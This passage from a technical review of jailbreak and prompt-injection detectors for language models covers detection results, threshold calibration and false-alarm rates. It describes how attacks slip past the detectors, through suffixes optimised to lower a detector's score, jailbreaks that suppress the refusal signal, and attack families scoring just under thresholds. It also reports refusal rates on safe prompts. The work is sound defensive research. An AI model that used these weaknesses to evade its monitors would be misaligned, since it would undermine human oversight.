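The results are mainly F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms in one number. F1 is twice the number of attacks caught, divided by the sum of that doubled figure, the false alarms and the misses. The hypothetical detector that caught 90 of 100 attacks and raised 9 false alarms has an F1 of 180/199, or 0.90. Like precision, F1 changes with the mix of attacks and benign inputs in the test. The table shows the results for text.

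| Model | F1, shared | F1, threshold-only | F1, fully calibrated | Realised FPR, threshold-only | Realised FPR, fully calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 4.3% | 6.0% |
| Gemma-4 | 0.62 | 0.79 | not tested | 2.3% | not tested |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| SmolVLM2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

On Gemma-3, the fully calibrated detector caught 77% of the text attacks but flagged 36 of 600 benign prompts, 60 times the share allowed on the validation set. On Phi-3.5 it caught 66% of attacks and flagged 3 benign prompts, and on SmolVLM2 it caught 40% and flagged one. SmolVLM2's F1 was low when only the threshold was calibrated because no threshold met the false-positive limit with the shared settings.

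Azov and colleagues kept Gemma-4 out of the search for shared settings, so its results are a test of how well those settings transfer. Changing only the threshold raised its F1 by 0.17 on text and from 0.68 to 0.98 on images. The choice of layers and neighbours evidently transferred much better than the threshold.

More tuning could also increase false alarms. On images, the threshold-only version for Phi-3.5 caught 630 of 646 attacks and flagged none of 460 benign inputs. The fully calibrated version caught all 646 attacks but flagged 49 benign inputs, or 10.7%. Its threshold was 0.06, so a few malicious neighbours out of 88 were enough to raise an alarm. All the benign images in the validation set came from one collection. The test images came from other collections, including LLaVA-Bench, and the detector flagged 37% of the LLaVA-Bench images.

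Attack detection was just as uneven. On Gemma-3, the fully calibrated detector missed all 140 attacks from Astra, a set of injections that the researchers had rendered as text in images, but only 1% of those from another set of visual injections. On Phi-3.5, it missed none from either set, although neither was in the training data. But it missed 32% of text injections, even though the reference set contained 10,000 injections from the same source.

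Learning more from the labelled examples can also make a detector less stable. RCS-KCD, the closest earlier design, trains a small network to separate benign and malicious activations before it compares neighbours. Azov and colleagues trained that network three times on Gemma-3, changing only the random seed, and got F1 scores of 0.939, 0.954 and 0.322 on text.

### Comparison with stored gradients

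GradSafe, which Xie, Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, pairs the prompt with the answer "Sure" and computes the gradient for that answer. It relies on the assumption that harmful prompts produce gradients that are similar to each other and unlike those from harmless prompts.

To set up GradSafe, the developer computes the gradients for a few harmful and harmless prompts and divides them into slices, one for each row and column of the model's parameter matrices. GradSafe compares slices by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. It keeps a slice if the average similarity among harmful prompts exceeds the average similarity between harmful and harmless prompts by more than a cut-off, usually 1. For example, it keeps a slice with averages of 0.8 and −0.3, because the gap is 1.1. GradSafe then scores a new prompt by the average similarity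 between its slices and the stored harmful ones, and flags the prompt if the score is above 0.25.

Computing a gradient requires a backward pass through the model as well as the usual forward pass. Lin and colleagues consider this a drawback of using the method in deployment.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* reports tests by MTK's developers in which GradSafe caught 71% of jailbreaks with optimised suffixes on Llama-2 and flagged 4% of ordinary benign prompts. Its AUROC over ten kinds of jailbreak averaged 0.813 on that model but only 0.380 on Vicuna, another open chat model. On Vicuna, its AUROC was 0.012 against an attack that combines a handwritten template with a random search for a suffix. This means GradSafe almost always gave the attack a lower score than the benign prompt.

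The use of "Sure" may explain this. A successful jailbreak has often already made a compliant opening likely, so the model needs little change to produce one, and the gradient no longer resembles that of a plain harmful request. Lin and colleagues found a similar split on Llama 3 with harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. GradSafe classified 94.7% of inputs correctly when the attack was AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks. It caught almost no prompts from two other attacks, where its accuracy was about 50% on roughly equal numbers of attack and benign prompts.

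### Similarity to refusal

HiddenDetect, introduced by Jiang, Gao and colleagues in 2025 for models that read both images and text, compares activations with a stored vector that represents refusal. The vector stands for answers that begin with words such as "Sorry" or "I cannot". For each of a chosen set of layers, the detector computes the cosine similarity between this vector $r$ and the activation of the prompt's last token. The score can be written as

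$$s = \sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{h_l^\top r}{\lVert h_l \rVert\,\lVert r \rVert}$$

and a high score means that the model is leaning towards refusal. This is how MTK's developers describe the method. Azov and colleagues, who ran the released code, describe it as a distance from benign reference points.

A jailbreak works by stopping the refusal that HiddenDetect's score measures. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken this refusal signal, so the most successful attacks may be the hardest for HiddenDetect to catch. Some of the signal can remain in the middle layers if the model begins to move towards refusal before the jailbreak takes effect.

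MTK's developers report that HiddenDetect caught 83% of the suffix attacks on Llama-2 and flagged 5% of ordinary benign prompts. Its average AUROC across ten kinds of jailbreak, however, ranged from 0.584 on Llama 3 to 0.895 on Vicuna.

Prompt injections pose a different problem, because they often contain no request that a model would refuse. In Azov and colleagues' tests, HiddenDetect caught 83% of text jailbreaks but only 30% of text injections, with an actual false positive rate of 2%. It missed at least 98% of the injections added to general instructions and to yes/no questions, but only 12% of those added to hotel reviews.

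Both groups also tested it on FigStep, a set of jailbreaks presented as images of text, with a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. MTK's developers measured an AUROC of 0.877. Azov and colleagues used a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of benign inputs, and the detector missed all 200 attacks. The two groups used different benign images, but both results could hold even on the same images, because attacks can score higher than most benign inputs and still fall below a strict threshold.

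### Rank trajectories

MTK stores 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts, called anchors. The malicious anchors are plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. At each layer, the detector sorts all 1,600 anchors by distance from the new prompt's last-token activation. It then finds the $k$ nearest benign anchors and averages their positions in the sorted list.

If no malicious anchor is closer than any of these benign ones, they occupy positions 1 to $k$ and the average is $(k+1)/2$. Each closer malicious anchor pushes a benign anchor down by one place. If $m_j$ malicious anchors lie closer than the $j$-th nearest benign anchor, the average rank is therefore

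$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

Suppose $k = 3$. A prompt with $m = (0, 0, 1)$ has its nearest benign anchors in positions 1, 2 and 4, which average 2.33. For $m = (4, 5, 7)$, the positions are 5, 7 and 10, which average 7.33. With the default $k = 10$, the rank can range from 5.5, when the ten nearest anchors are all benign, to 805.5, when every malicious anchor is closer than the nearest benign one.

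Calculating the rank at every layer gives the prompt's trajectory. A typical benign prompt stays near the minimum rank throughout. In MTK's plots, AutoDAN jailbreaks moved towards the malicious anchors in the middle layers, roughly 16 to 20, and drifted towards the benign anchors after about layer 22.

An isolation forest, trained only on the trajectories of benign prompts, then turns the list of ranks into a score. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so each trajectory is a point with 32 coordinates, and every random cut divides the points by their rank at one layer. Suppose the benign ranks at layer 18 run from 5.5 to 40 but are nearly all below 12, and a jailbreak has a rank of 35. A random cut at that layer has a 67% chance of falling between 12 and 35. Such a cut leaves the jailbreak with only a handful of benign trajectories, and a few more cuts will isolate it.

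The forest averages the number of cuts over 500 trees, each grown from 512 benign trajectories. For samples of that size, a prompt that takes 11.6 cuts on average scores 0.5, and one that takes 5 scores 0.74. The score reflects unusual ranks at particular layers and unusual combinations of ranks. It does not depend on the order of the layers, although the method is named after the path from one layer to the next. If the developer shuffled the 32 layers in the same way for every prompt, the forest would work exactly as before.

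On Llama-2, MTK caught 95% of attacks at an FPR of 5%, and all the attacks it caught were suffix attacks. At the same threshold, it flagged 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Its developers call such prompts "pseudo-malicious" and give the example "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?"

The 2% figure should be treated with caution because MTK's benign anchors included 200 prompts from OR-Bench, the same collection that supplied the pseudo-malicious test prompts. The developers also used only OR-Bench prompts that the model didn't refuse, so the figure leaves out the benign requests that the model is worst at distinguishing from harmful ones. The ordinary benign test prompts also came from a collection that had supplied 300 anchors, and the attacks were built on requests from AdvBench, which had supplied 100.

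MTK did better than the other detectors across models and attacks. The table gives each detector's average AUROC over ten kinds of jailbreak. MTK's developers measured all the scores.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 0.813 | 0.632 | 0.473 | 0.380 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.776 | 0.584 | 0.789 | 0.895 |
| MTK | 0.940 | 0.944 | 0.953 | 0.923 |

MTK was much less effective at strict thresholds. In a separate test on suffix attacks, it caught 93% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. HiddenDetect caught 3% at the 0.1% rate.

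The choice of anchors also matters. In tests on Llama-2 with three kinds of attack, the average AUROC rose from 0.838 with 200 anchors of each kind to 0.938 with 800, then fell to 0.906 with 1,600. Across nine pairings of a benign and a malicious source, the AUROC averaged 0.880. The best figures come from the mixture used in the main tests, though the developers describe the method as robust to these choices. Dependence on the anchors may be one reason MTK missed most of an attack family in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests.

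MTK's developers also attacked each detector directly, by giving the program that optimises jailbreak suffixes a second objective of lowering the detector's score. HiddenDetect then caught 4% of the attacks on Llama-2 and 0% of those on Vicuna, and GradSafe caught 12% and 0%. MTK still caught 76% and 85%.

That comparison is somewhat uneven because an optimiser can follow the gradient of a cosine similarity, but a rank changes only in jumps and has no useful gradient. The developers therefore used a stand-in for the rank, having the optimiser reduce the distance to benign anchors and increase the distance to malicious ones. A better stand-in might make the attack more effective, and the developers acknowledge that a future attack could keep its activations among benign ones at every layer.

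They estimate that 17% of these attacks on Llama-2 both evaded MTK and succeeded as jailbreaks. They multiplied the share that succeeded, 72%, by the share that MTK missed, 24%, which assumes that the two outcomes are independent. The true figure could be as high as 24% if every attack that evaded MTK also succeeded.

### Detection without attack templates

Lin and colleagues train their detector, ALERT, only on benign prompts and plainly worded harmful requests. They designed it to find the harmful request inside a jailbreak, whatever template surrounds it.

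The detector reads the MLP in the fourth layer, where the researchers found large differences between benign, harmful and jailbreak prompts. In many recent models, this network computes two vectors from the same input $x$ and multiplies them number by number:

$$h = (W_c\,x) \odot \sigma(W_g\,x)$$

Here $W_c$ and $W_g$ are matrices of learned weights and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The researchers call the first factor the context features and the second the gating features. A large value in one factor disappears from the product if the matching value in the other is close to zero, so the product can hide a signal that each factor contains.

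To test this, Lin and colleagues looked for features that could carry over from plain harmful requests to jailbreaks. On such a feature, the harmful average should be close to the jailbreak average and far from the benign one. They picked the 200 best features of each type on Llama 3. In both factors, the jailbreak averages were all within one standard deviation of the harmful ones, while many of the benign averages were further away. In the layer's ordinary activations, even the benign averages were all within one standard deviation of the harmful ones, which makes it much harder for a classifier to tell benign prompts from harmful ones.

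ALERT then averages each factor over all the tokens in the prompt, giving less weight to tokens that lie far from the average token in the training data. This reduces the influence of strange strings and other odd parts of a template. Two small classifiers, one for each factor, score the results, and ALERT averages their scores. Unlike an anomaly detector, ALERT treats strangeness as noise to remove before judging the content. It should therefore let through a harmless request in a jailbreak template, and probably also an injected instruction to praise a hotel breakfast.

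On AutoDAN jailbreaks against Llama 3, a version without any of these steps was 48.6% accurate. Choosing the layer raised accuracy only to 49.0%. Reading the two factors separately raised it to 93.8%, and weighting the tokens raised it to 97.6%.

ALERT's accuracy averaged 96.3% on Llama 3, 94.4% on Mistral and 90.0% on Vicuna over nine combinations of three prompt collections and three attacks. JBShield, which normally uses jailbreak examples for calibration, averaged between 49% and 51% under the same conditions and missed nearly every attack. These results support the claim that a detector can learn from plain harmful requests and still catch jailbreaks, at least for the three attacks tested.

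Accuracy alone again doesn't show how many benign prompts were flagged, but here the F1 scores make it possible to work that out. In six of the nine tests on prompts from StrongREJECT, another collection of harmful requests, ALERT had an accuracy of 94.53% and an F1 of 94.81%. If half the inputs were benign, these figures imply that it caught every jailbreak but also flagged about 11% of the benign prompts. For two of the attacks on Llama 3 with AdvBench requests, the same calculation gives an FPR of about 1%.

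## How the alarm threshold is set

A detector flags an input $x$ if its score $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Some detectors also flag scores equal to $\tau$, which matters only when many inputs share the same score. The choice of threshold is important because detections can fall sharply when it is strict, as MTK's did.

### Four rules

The simplest rule uses only benign examples. Tehabsim and colleagues write it as

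$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

where $C$ is the calibration set, $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate the developer will accept, and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the score that a share $1-\alpha$ of the calibration examples do not exceed. In one of their settings, $C$ was 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. With 200 scores, an $\alpha$ of 5% leaves ten above the threshold and an $\alpha$ of 1% leaves two. Attacks play no part in the calculation, so the true-positive rate is whatever results.

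*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) sets its threshold at the 90th percentile of safe examples, which gives a false-positive rate of about 10%. The method's reported F1 score varies little across thresholds from the 10th to the 99th percentile. But F1 scores can be similar even when the number of false alarms differs greatly. For example, in a test with 100 attacks and 100 benign inputs, a detector that catches 95 attacks and raises 10 false alarms has an F1 of 0.93. If a stricter threshold catches 90 attacks with 1 false alarm, the F1 is 0.94.

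A developer who has attack examples can instead choose the threshold that gives the lowest miss rate while keeping the false-positive rate under a cap. Azov and colleagues did this with a cap of 0.1%. For a fixed score, the method sets the same threshold as a quantile of the benign scores. Lowering the threshold never catches fewer attacks, so the lowest threshold that satisfies the cap is always the best, whatever the attacks look like.

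The attack examples matter only if the developer is also choosing the score. Azov and colleagues searched 175 combinations of neighbour count, compression and layer range, and kept the one that missed the fewest validation attacks. The chosen settings missed 4% of those text attacks on Gemma-3 and 3% on Phi-3.5. They missed 23% and 34% of the test attacks, which came from other sources. The cap limits false alarms on the validation set, but a low miss rate there is weak evidence that the detector will catch new attacks.

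The threshold can also be based on the scores of known attacks. Setting it at the 10th percentile of those scores means the detector catches 90% of the attacks, but it doesn't limit the false-positive rate. The threshold also depends on the mix of attacks. If 90 of 100 known attacks belong to an easy family with high scores and 10 to a hard family with low scores, the threshold can fall between the two families, and the detector then catches 90% of the attacks overall but none of the hard ones.

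Alarm thresholds chosen purely in this way seem uncommon. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the 0.9 quantile of malicious examples' distances to choose layers and analyse the results, not to raise alarms. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a perplexity filter, reports both kinds of error for the default threshold, which caught 49 of 50 attacks with optimised suffixes and flagged 0.04% of a benign set. With only 50 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from 89% to almost 100%. NVIDIA also warns of significantly more false positives on code and on languages other than English.

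The last rule sweeps over the threshold and the make-up of the score together. Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, applied it to diffusion language models, which start from an answer made entirely of blanks and fill it in over several passes. One linear probe reads the activations of the prompt and gives a score $p_P$. Another reads the activations at the blank answer positions and gives $p_R$. The combined score is

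$$s(x) = \lambda\, p_P(x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_R(x)$$

The researchers tried many pairs of $\lambda$ and $\tau$ on a validation set and recorded the share of harmful requests each pair missed and the share of benign requests it flagged. They discarded any pair that had higher rates of both errors than another pair, then chose one from the rest that balanced the two.

On LLaDA, one of these models, the system refused 0.7% of benign requests from standard benchmarks. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, it refused 15.6%, though the model refused 12.2% without the detector. Flagging a prompt whenever either probe flagged it raised the system's refusal rate on XSTest to 20.0%, because that rule includes both probes' false alarms.

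A sweep fixes how missed attacks are weighed against false alarms, but it doesn't fix either error rate in advance. The developer may not have chosen that weighting deliberately. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025), for example, maximises a weighted combination of measures that includes balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of benign inputs let through. On balanced accuracy alone, a detector that catches 95% of attacks with an FPR of 8% scores 93.5%, and one that catches 85% with an FPR of 1% scores 92%, so the first ranks higher despite raising eight times as many false alarms. A developer who knows how harmful each kind of error is can choose better weights.

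| Rule | Examples needed | What it fixes | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign quantile** | Benign | FPR on the calibration set | TPR |
| **Lowest miss rate under an FPR cap** | Benign and attacks | An upper limit on FPR in the validation set | Misses among new attacks |
| **Attack percentile** | Attacks | TPR on known attacks | FPR |
| **Joint sweep** | Benign and attacks | The trade-off between misses and false alarms on validation data | Each rate on its own |

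### The conformal rule

Even a threshold set at a quantile of benign scores gives an average false positive rate slightly above its target. If ten of 200 calibration scores lie above the threshold, the rate on the calibration set is 5%, but new inputs from the same source will exceed the threshold 5.5% of the time on average. With the same number of scores and a target of 1%, the average is 1.5%.

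Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods with guarantees for finite samples, corrects this by treating the new input as one more member of the sample. The developer sorts the $n$ benign scores from lowest to highest and calculates

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, and the detector flags any input that scores above it.

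The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the $n$ calibration scores and the new benign score is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this condition. If no scores are tied, the new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It exceeds the $k$-th smallest calibration score only if its rank is above $k$, and there are $n+1-k$ such ranks. The probability of a false alarm is therefore

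$$\frac{n+1-k}{n+1} = 1 - \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Ties can only lower this probability. The argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution, so it works as well for clustered activations as for normally distributed ones. It also holds for a poor score, so a detector that gave every input a random number would meet the same false-positive target while catching almost no attacks.

With $n = 200$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, $k$ is 190.95 rounded up, or 191. Nine calibration scores therefore lie above the threshold, and a new benign input has a 10 in 201 (5.0%) chance of exceeding it.

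That 5.0% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The developer has only one set, and if it happens to contain few unusual prompts, the threshold will be too low. If the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the threshold's FPR follows a beta distribution with parameters $n+1-k$ and $k$, here 10 and 191. Its standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points. The true rate is between about 2.7% and 7.7% for 90% of calibration sets, and above 5% for about 45% of them.

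Tehabsim and colleagues measured a realised rate of 5.4% for MTK on Llama-2, which is therefore unremarkable. They note that some deviation is expected with 200 calibration prompts. Measuring the rate on 500 test prompts adds further error, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point if the true rate is 5%.

More calibration data reduces the spread. With 1,000 benign examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 percentage points. A developer who can't get more data can choose a stricter threshold instead. To be 95% sure that the true false positive rate is at most 5%, the developer with 200 examples would set the threshold so that only four of them exceed it. The average rate then drops to 2.5%, but the detector misses more attacks.

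An equivalent version of the rule gives each input a p-value. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, calculate it as

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where the $s_i$ are the calibration scores and # counts how many of them are at least as high as the new one. If three of 200 calibration scores are that high, the p-value is 4/201, or 2.0%. Flagging every input with a p-value of at most $\alpha$ gives the same decisions as the threshold rule. Qian and colleagues calibrate on known attacks, because they want to know whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a new source. For them, a false alarm is a familiar attack that the system mistakes for a new kind.

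The scoring method must also be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration scores. The search by Azov and colleagues did not meet this condition, because they used the same validation set to choose the settings and the threshold. A setting can be chosen partly because it happens to suit those benign examples, and new ones will then tend to score higher. Using a separate benign set for the final threshold avoids this problem. Exchangeability also fails if real users send prompts unlike those in the calibration set, and collecting more data from the same source does not correct that.

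Guaranteeing a limit on false positives can cause a detector to miss more true cases. Zhu et al. (2025) found in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, a paper on recognising machine-written text, that direct use of conformal prediction sharply reduced detection. They propose a modified version to recover some of the loss.

### Checking the threshold at every step

Some detectors compute a new score for every token of the answer, which gives each benign input many chances to cross the threshold. If each token had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 81% of benign answers would trigger at least one within 32 tokens. To keep the rate at 5% per answer, the rate per token would have to be 0.16%. Neighbouring tokens have similar scores in practice, so the gap between the two rates is smaller, but a developer can't tell how much smaller without measuring the false alarm rate on whole answers.

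*TERM* (2026) monitors attention entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its attention. It calibrates the alarm threshold on whole sequences so that at most 5% of benign training runs raise any alarm in 32 steps. Attack prompts raised at least one alarm within those steps 75% of the time.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to ignore isolated threshold crossings. Liu and colleagues smooth their score over several tokens and raise an alert only if it stays at or above the threshold for three steps in a row. Qian and colleagues average their evidence over ten prompts and also wait for three consecutive crossings. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a false crossing, the chance that any given three consecutive steps all cross is about 1 in 8,000. However, if a harmless input is unusual throughout, its score may stay high at every step, and waiting for three crossings won't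 prevent the false alarm.

### What small samples can guarantee

Guaranteeing a low false positive rate takes a minimum number of benign calibration examples, however good the detector is. A new benign input has a 1 in $n+1$ chance of scoring higher than all $n$ calibration examples, so even with the threshold at the highest calibration score, the guaranteed rate cannot be lower than $1/(n+1)$. With 200 examples, the limit is about 0.5%. A guarantee of 0.1% takes at least 999 examples, and one of 0.01% takes at least 9,999. With too few examples for the target, the conformal formula gives $k = n+1$, but there are only $n$ scores to choose from.

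Azov and colleagues had 1,000 benign images in their validation set, so their 0.1% cap on false alarms allowed one image to be flagged. If no scores are tied, a new image from the same source would exceed a threshold that flags one of the 1,000 with probability 2/1,001, or about 0.2%, twice the cap. The conformal rule would have set the threshold at the highest of the 1,000 scores. For text, they had 14,292 benign prompts and could allow 14 false alarms, so the probability would be much closer to the cap.

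A small test set also limits how low a false alarm rate can be confirmed. Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 benign inputs. If its true false alarm rate were $p$, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is 0.1%. The test therefore supports the claim that the rate is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence, but not that it is zero. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after $N$ inputs without a false alarm is $3/N$.

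Azov and colleagues' threshold-only detector for Phi-3.5 flagged none of 460 benign images. They put the upper limit on its false-positive rate at 0.8%, using a two-sided interval that gives a slightly higher limit than the rule of thumb. The result is therefore compatible with a rate eight times their cap.

The fully calibrated detector for the same model raised 3 false alarms in 600 text prompts, which gives a 95% interval for the true rate of about 0.1% to 1.5%. A detector with a true rate of 0.1% would raise three or more false alarms in such a test about 2% of the time, so this detector's true rate is probably higher than 0.1%, but how much higher is uncertain. The 36 false alarms in 600 on Gemma-3 are far too many to be explained by chance at a true rate of 0.1%.

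### Extrapolating the tail

A developer with 2,000 benign examples who wants a false-positive rate of 0.01% has too few for the conformal rule. Extreme-value methods, which hydrologists use to estimate floods larger than any on record, offer a way to set a threshold beyond the highest score observed. The developer picks a high but well-populated level $u$, such as the score that 5% of benign inputs exceed. For most familiar continuous distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a sufficiently high level approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

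$$P(s - u > y \mid s > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the heaviness of the tail. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\beta}$. The developer fits both parameters to the scores above $u$ and solves for the threshold. If $\zeta$ is the share of benign inputs above $u$, the result is

$$\tau = u + \frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\zeta}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

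With 2,000 examples, 100 lie above $u$, the level that 5% of examples exceed. If the fit gives $\beta = 1$ and $\xi = 0$, the threshold for a 0.01% false-positive rate is 6.2 above $u$. It would be 12.3 above $u$ if $\xi$ were 0.2, and 3.6 above if $\xi$ were −0.2. The standard error of $\xi$ from 100 exceedances is about 0.1, which is barely small enough to distinguish between these cases. If the developer uses 6.2 and the true $\xi$ is 0.2, the false-positive rate is about 0.09%, nearly nine times the target.

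The method also assumes that the tail continues smoothly beyond the data. This assumption can fail because there are different types of prompts and activations often form clusters, as EleutherAI saw in its plots. If one benign prompt in 5,000 is in a language that produces very high anomaly scores, a sample of 2,000 prompts has a 67% chance of containing none in that language. The fitted curve would then not account for these prompts, which alone could raise the false-positive rate to 0.02%, twice the target.

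### Coarse scores

The conformal argument allows for tied scores, but ties can leave a developer without a usable threshold. If a share $\varphi$ of benign inputs receives the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything also flags those inputs. The false-positive rate is then at least $\varphi$, unless the threshold is set above every possible score and the detector flags nothing.

This is probably why no threshold met the 0.1% cap for SALLIE on SmolVLM2 with the shared text settings. Those settings take votes from 3 neighbours in each of 12 layers, so the score can only be a multiple of 1/36. The threshold with the fewest false alarms was 0.973, just above the second-highest possible score of 35/36 (0.972), so it flags an input only if all 36 votes are malicious. Since even this threshold exceeded the cap, at least 15 of the 14,292 benign prompts must have received 36 malicious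 votes.

Azov and colleagues searched for new settings for SmolVLM2 and chose 11 neighbours in each of 12 layers. That gives 132 votes and many more possible scores, and a threshold of 0.85 met the cap. The new settings also used different layers, so the finer scale may not be the only reason the threshold met the cap.

Monitors that ask a language model for a rating can have the same difficulty. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors that read the transcript of an AI agent's work and rate its suspiciousness from 1 to 10. The researchers wanted the most detections possible with a false-positive rate of at most 10%. A single whole-number rating allows only ten possible thresholds, so they averaged repeated ratings to get the score, which gives more possible thresholds when the ratings vary.

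A developer could also flag tied inputs at random. If 2% of benign inputs have the top score and the target false positive rate is 0.1%, flagging one in 20 of the inputs with that score meets the target. But the detector would then catch only one in 20 of the attacks with that score.

### An audit of five production classifiers

Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* checked the default thresholds of five production classifiers: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. These classifiers read text, not the activations of the model they protect, but the audit needs only a score for each prompt, so it can be run on any classifier, including activation-based detectors.

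The method is a permutation test based on paraphrases. If rewording a benign prompt makes no systematic difference to its score, the original and its paraphrases are exchangeable, and the original is equally likely to take any rank among them. Its rank then gives a p-value, as an input's rank among calibration examples does in a conformal detector. Over many such prompts, the p-values should be spread evenly across their possible values.

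Punjabi used 150 benign prompts from XSTest and the hard subset of OR-Bench. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of benign paraphrases. The p-values also deviated from a uniform distribution. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions ranged from 0.13 to 0.28 across classifiers, and every confidence interval excluded zero. The wording of a harmless request therefore systematically affected its score.

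These rejection rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, because both collections consist of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The sample is also small. Even if a rate of 11% were based on all 150 prompts, it would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

Punjabi then replaced the default threshold with a separate one for each prompt, derived from its paraphrases. This reduced the false-positive rate to 11–23%, but detection on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Llama Guard 4 detected 42%, while the other four detected only 10–14%, so they flagged harmful requests about as often as harmless ones, or less often.

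The design of the new threshold probably explains much of this loss. The paraphrases of a harmful request are harmful too, so a classifier that recognises the request in any wording gives them all similar scores, and the original doesn't stand out. A developer who wants to tell harmful requests from harmless ones has to compare each prompt with other people's benign prompts, and so again needs a calibration set that resembles real use.

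## What happens to a threshold on real traffic

A threshold is fixed, but the scores of benign inputs depend on what people send. Suppose a detector's scores for tidy instructions follow a normal distribution, and the developer sets the threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the average, so that 5% of these instructions score above it. Real users also paste in half-finished code, switch languages halfway through and leave out punctuation. If this raises the average benign score by one standard deviation, 26% of benign prompts score above the same threshold.

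The same shift raises the false-positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. A threshold set for a rate of 1% would give about 9%, and one set for 0.1% would give 1.8%. The conformal rule doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee covers only inputs that are exchangeable with the calibration set.

### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured the effect on four detectors that read internal signals (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe) and on a windowed perplexity filter. They ran all five on Llama-2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. They set each threshold for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to 500 benign prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot traffic.

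On new Dolly prompts, MTK's FPR on Llama-2 stayed close to 5%. The table shows the realised FPRs on ToxicChat.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

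With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly produce a rate of up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates are higher. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 rates exceeded 5%. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which caught an average of only 3.7% of attacks at that threshold.

Part of the problem for MTK is that 300 of its 800 benign anchors also came from Dolly, so it scores other Dolly prompts as especially normal. The linear probe was trained on the same anchors. But the perplexity filter has no reference set, and its FPR still rose to between 12% and 17%, so real prompts must also differ from Dolly in ways unrelated to the anchors.

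Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave a lower FPR than the Dolly threshold did, so the size of the calibration set doesn't explain the gap. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of jailbreaking made little difference, so a few obvious attacks in that data didn't cause the gap either. Thresholds set on either real-user collection transferred to the other better than thresholds set on Dolly did, but still imperfectly.

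A threshold that is too low for real traffic also makes detection look better than it is. On Llama-2, the linear probe caught an average of 95.4% of attacks across twelve attack families with the Dolly threshold. When the researchers instead set the threshold for a 5% FPR on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, the probe caught 70.5%. On Vicuna, the same change lowered its detection rate from 76.5% to 40.3%.

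### Attack families just below the threshold

Recalibrating on ToxicChat brought MTK's realised FPR to between 3.2% and 5.4%, depending on the model. Its detection rates then varied greatly between attack families. The table gives the AUROC and TPR for four of them. SAA combines a handwritten template with an optimised suffix, and DrAttack splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
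|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Translation into Zulu | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
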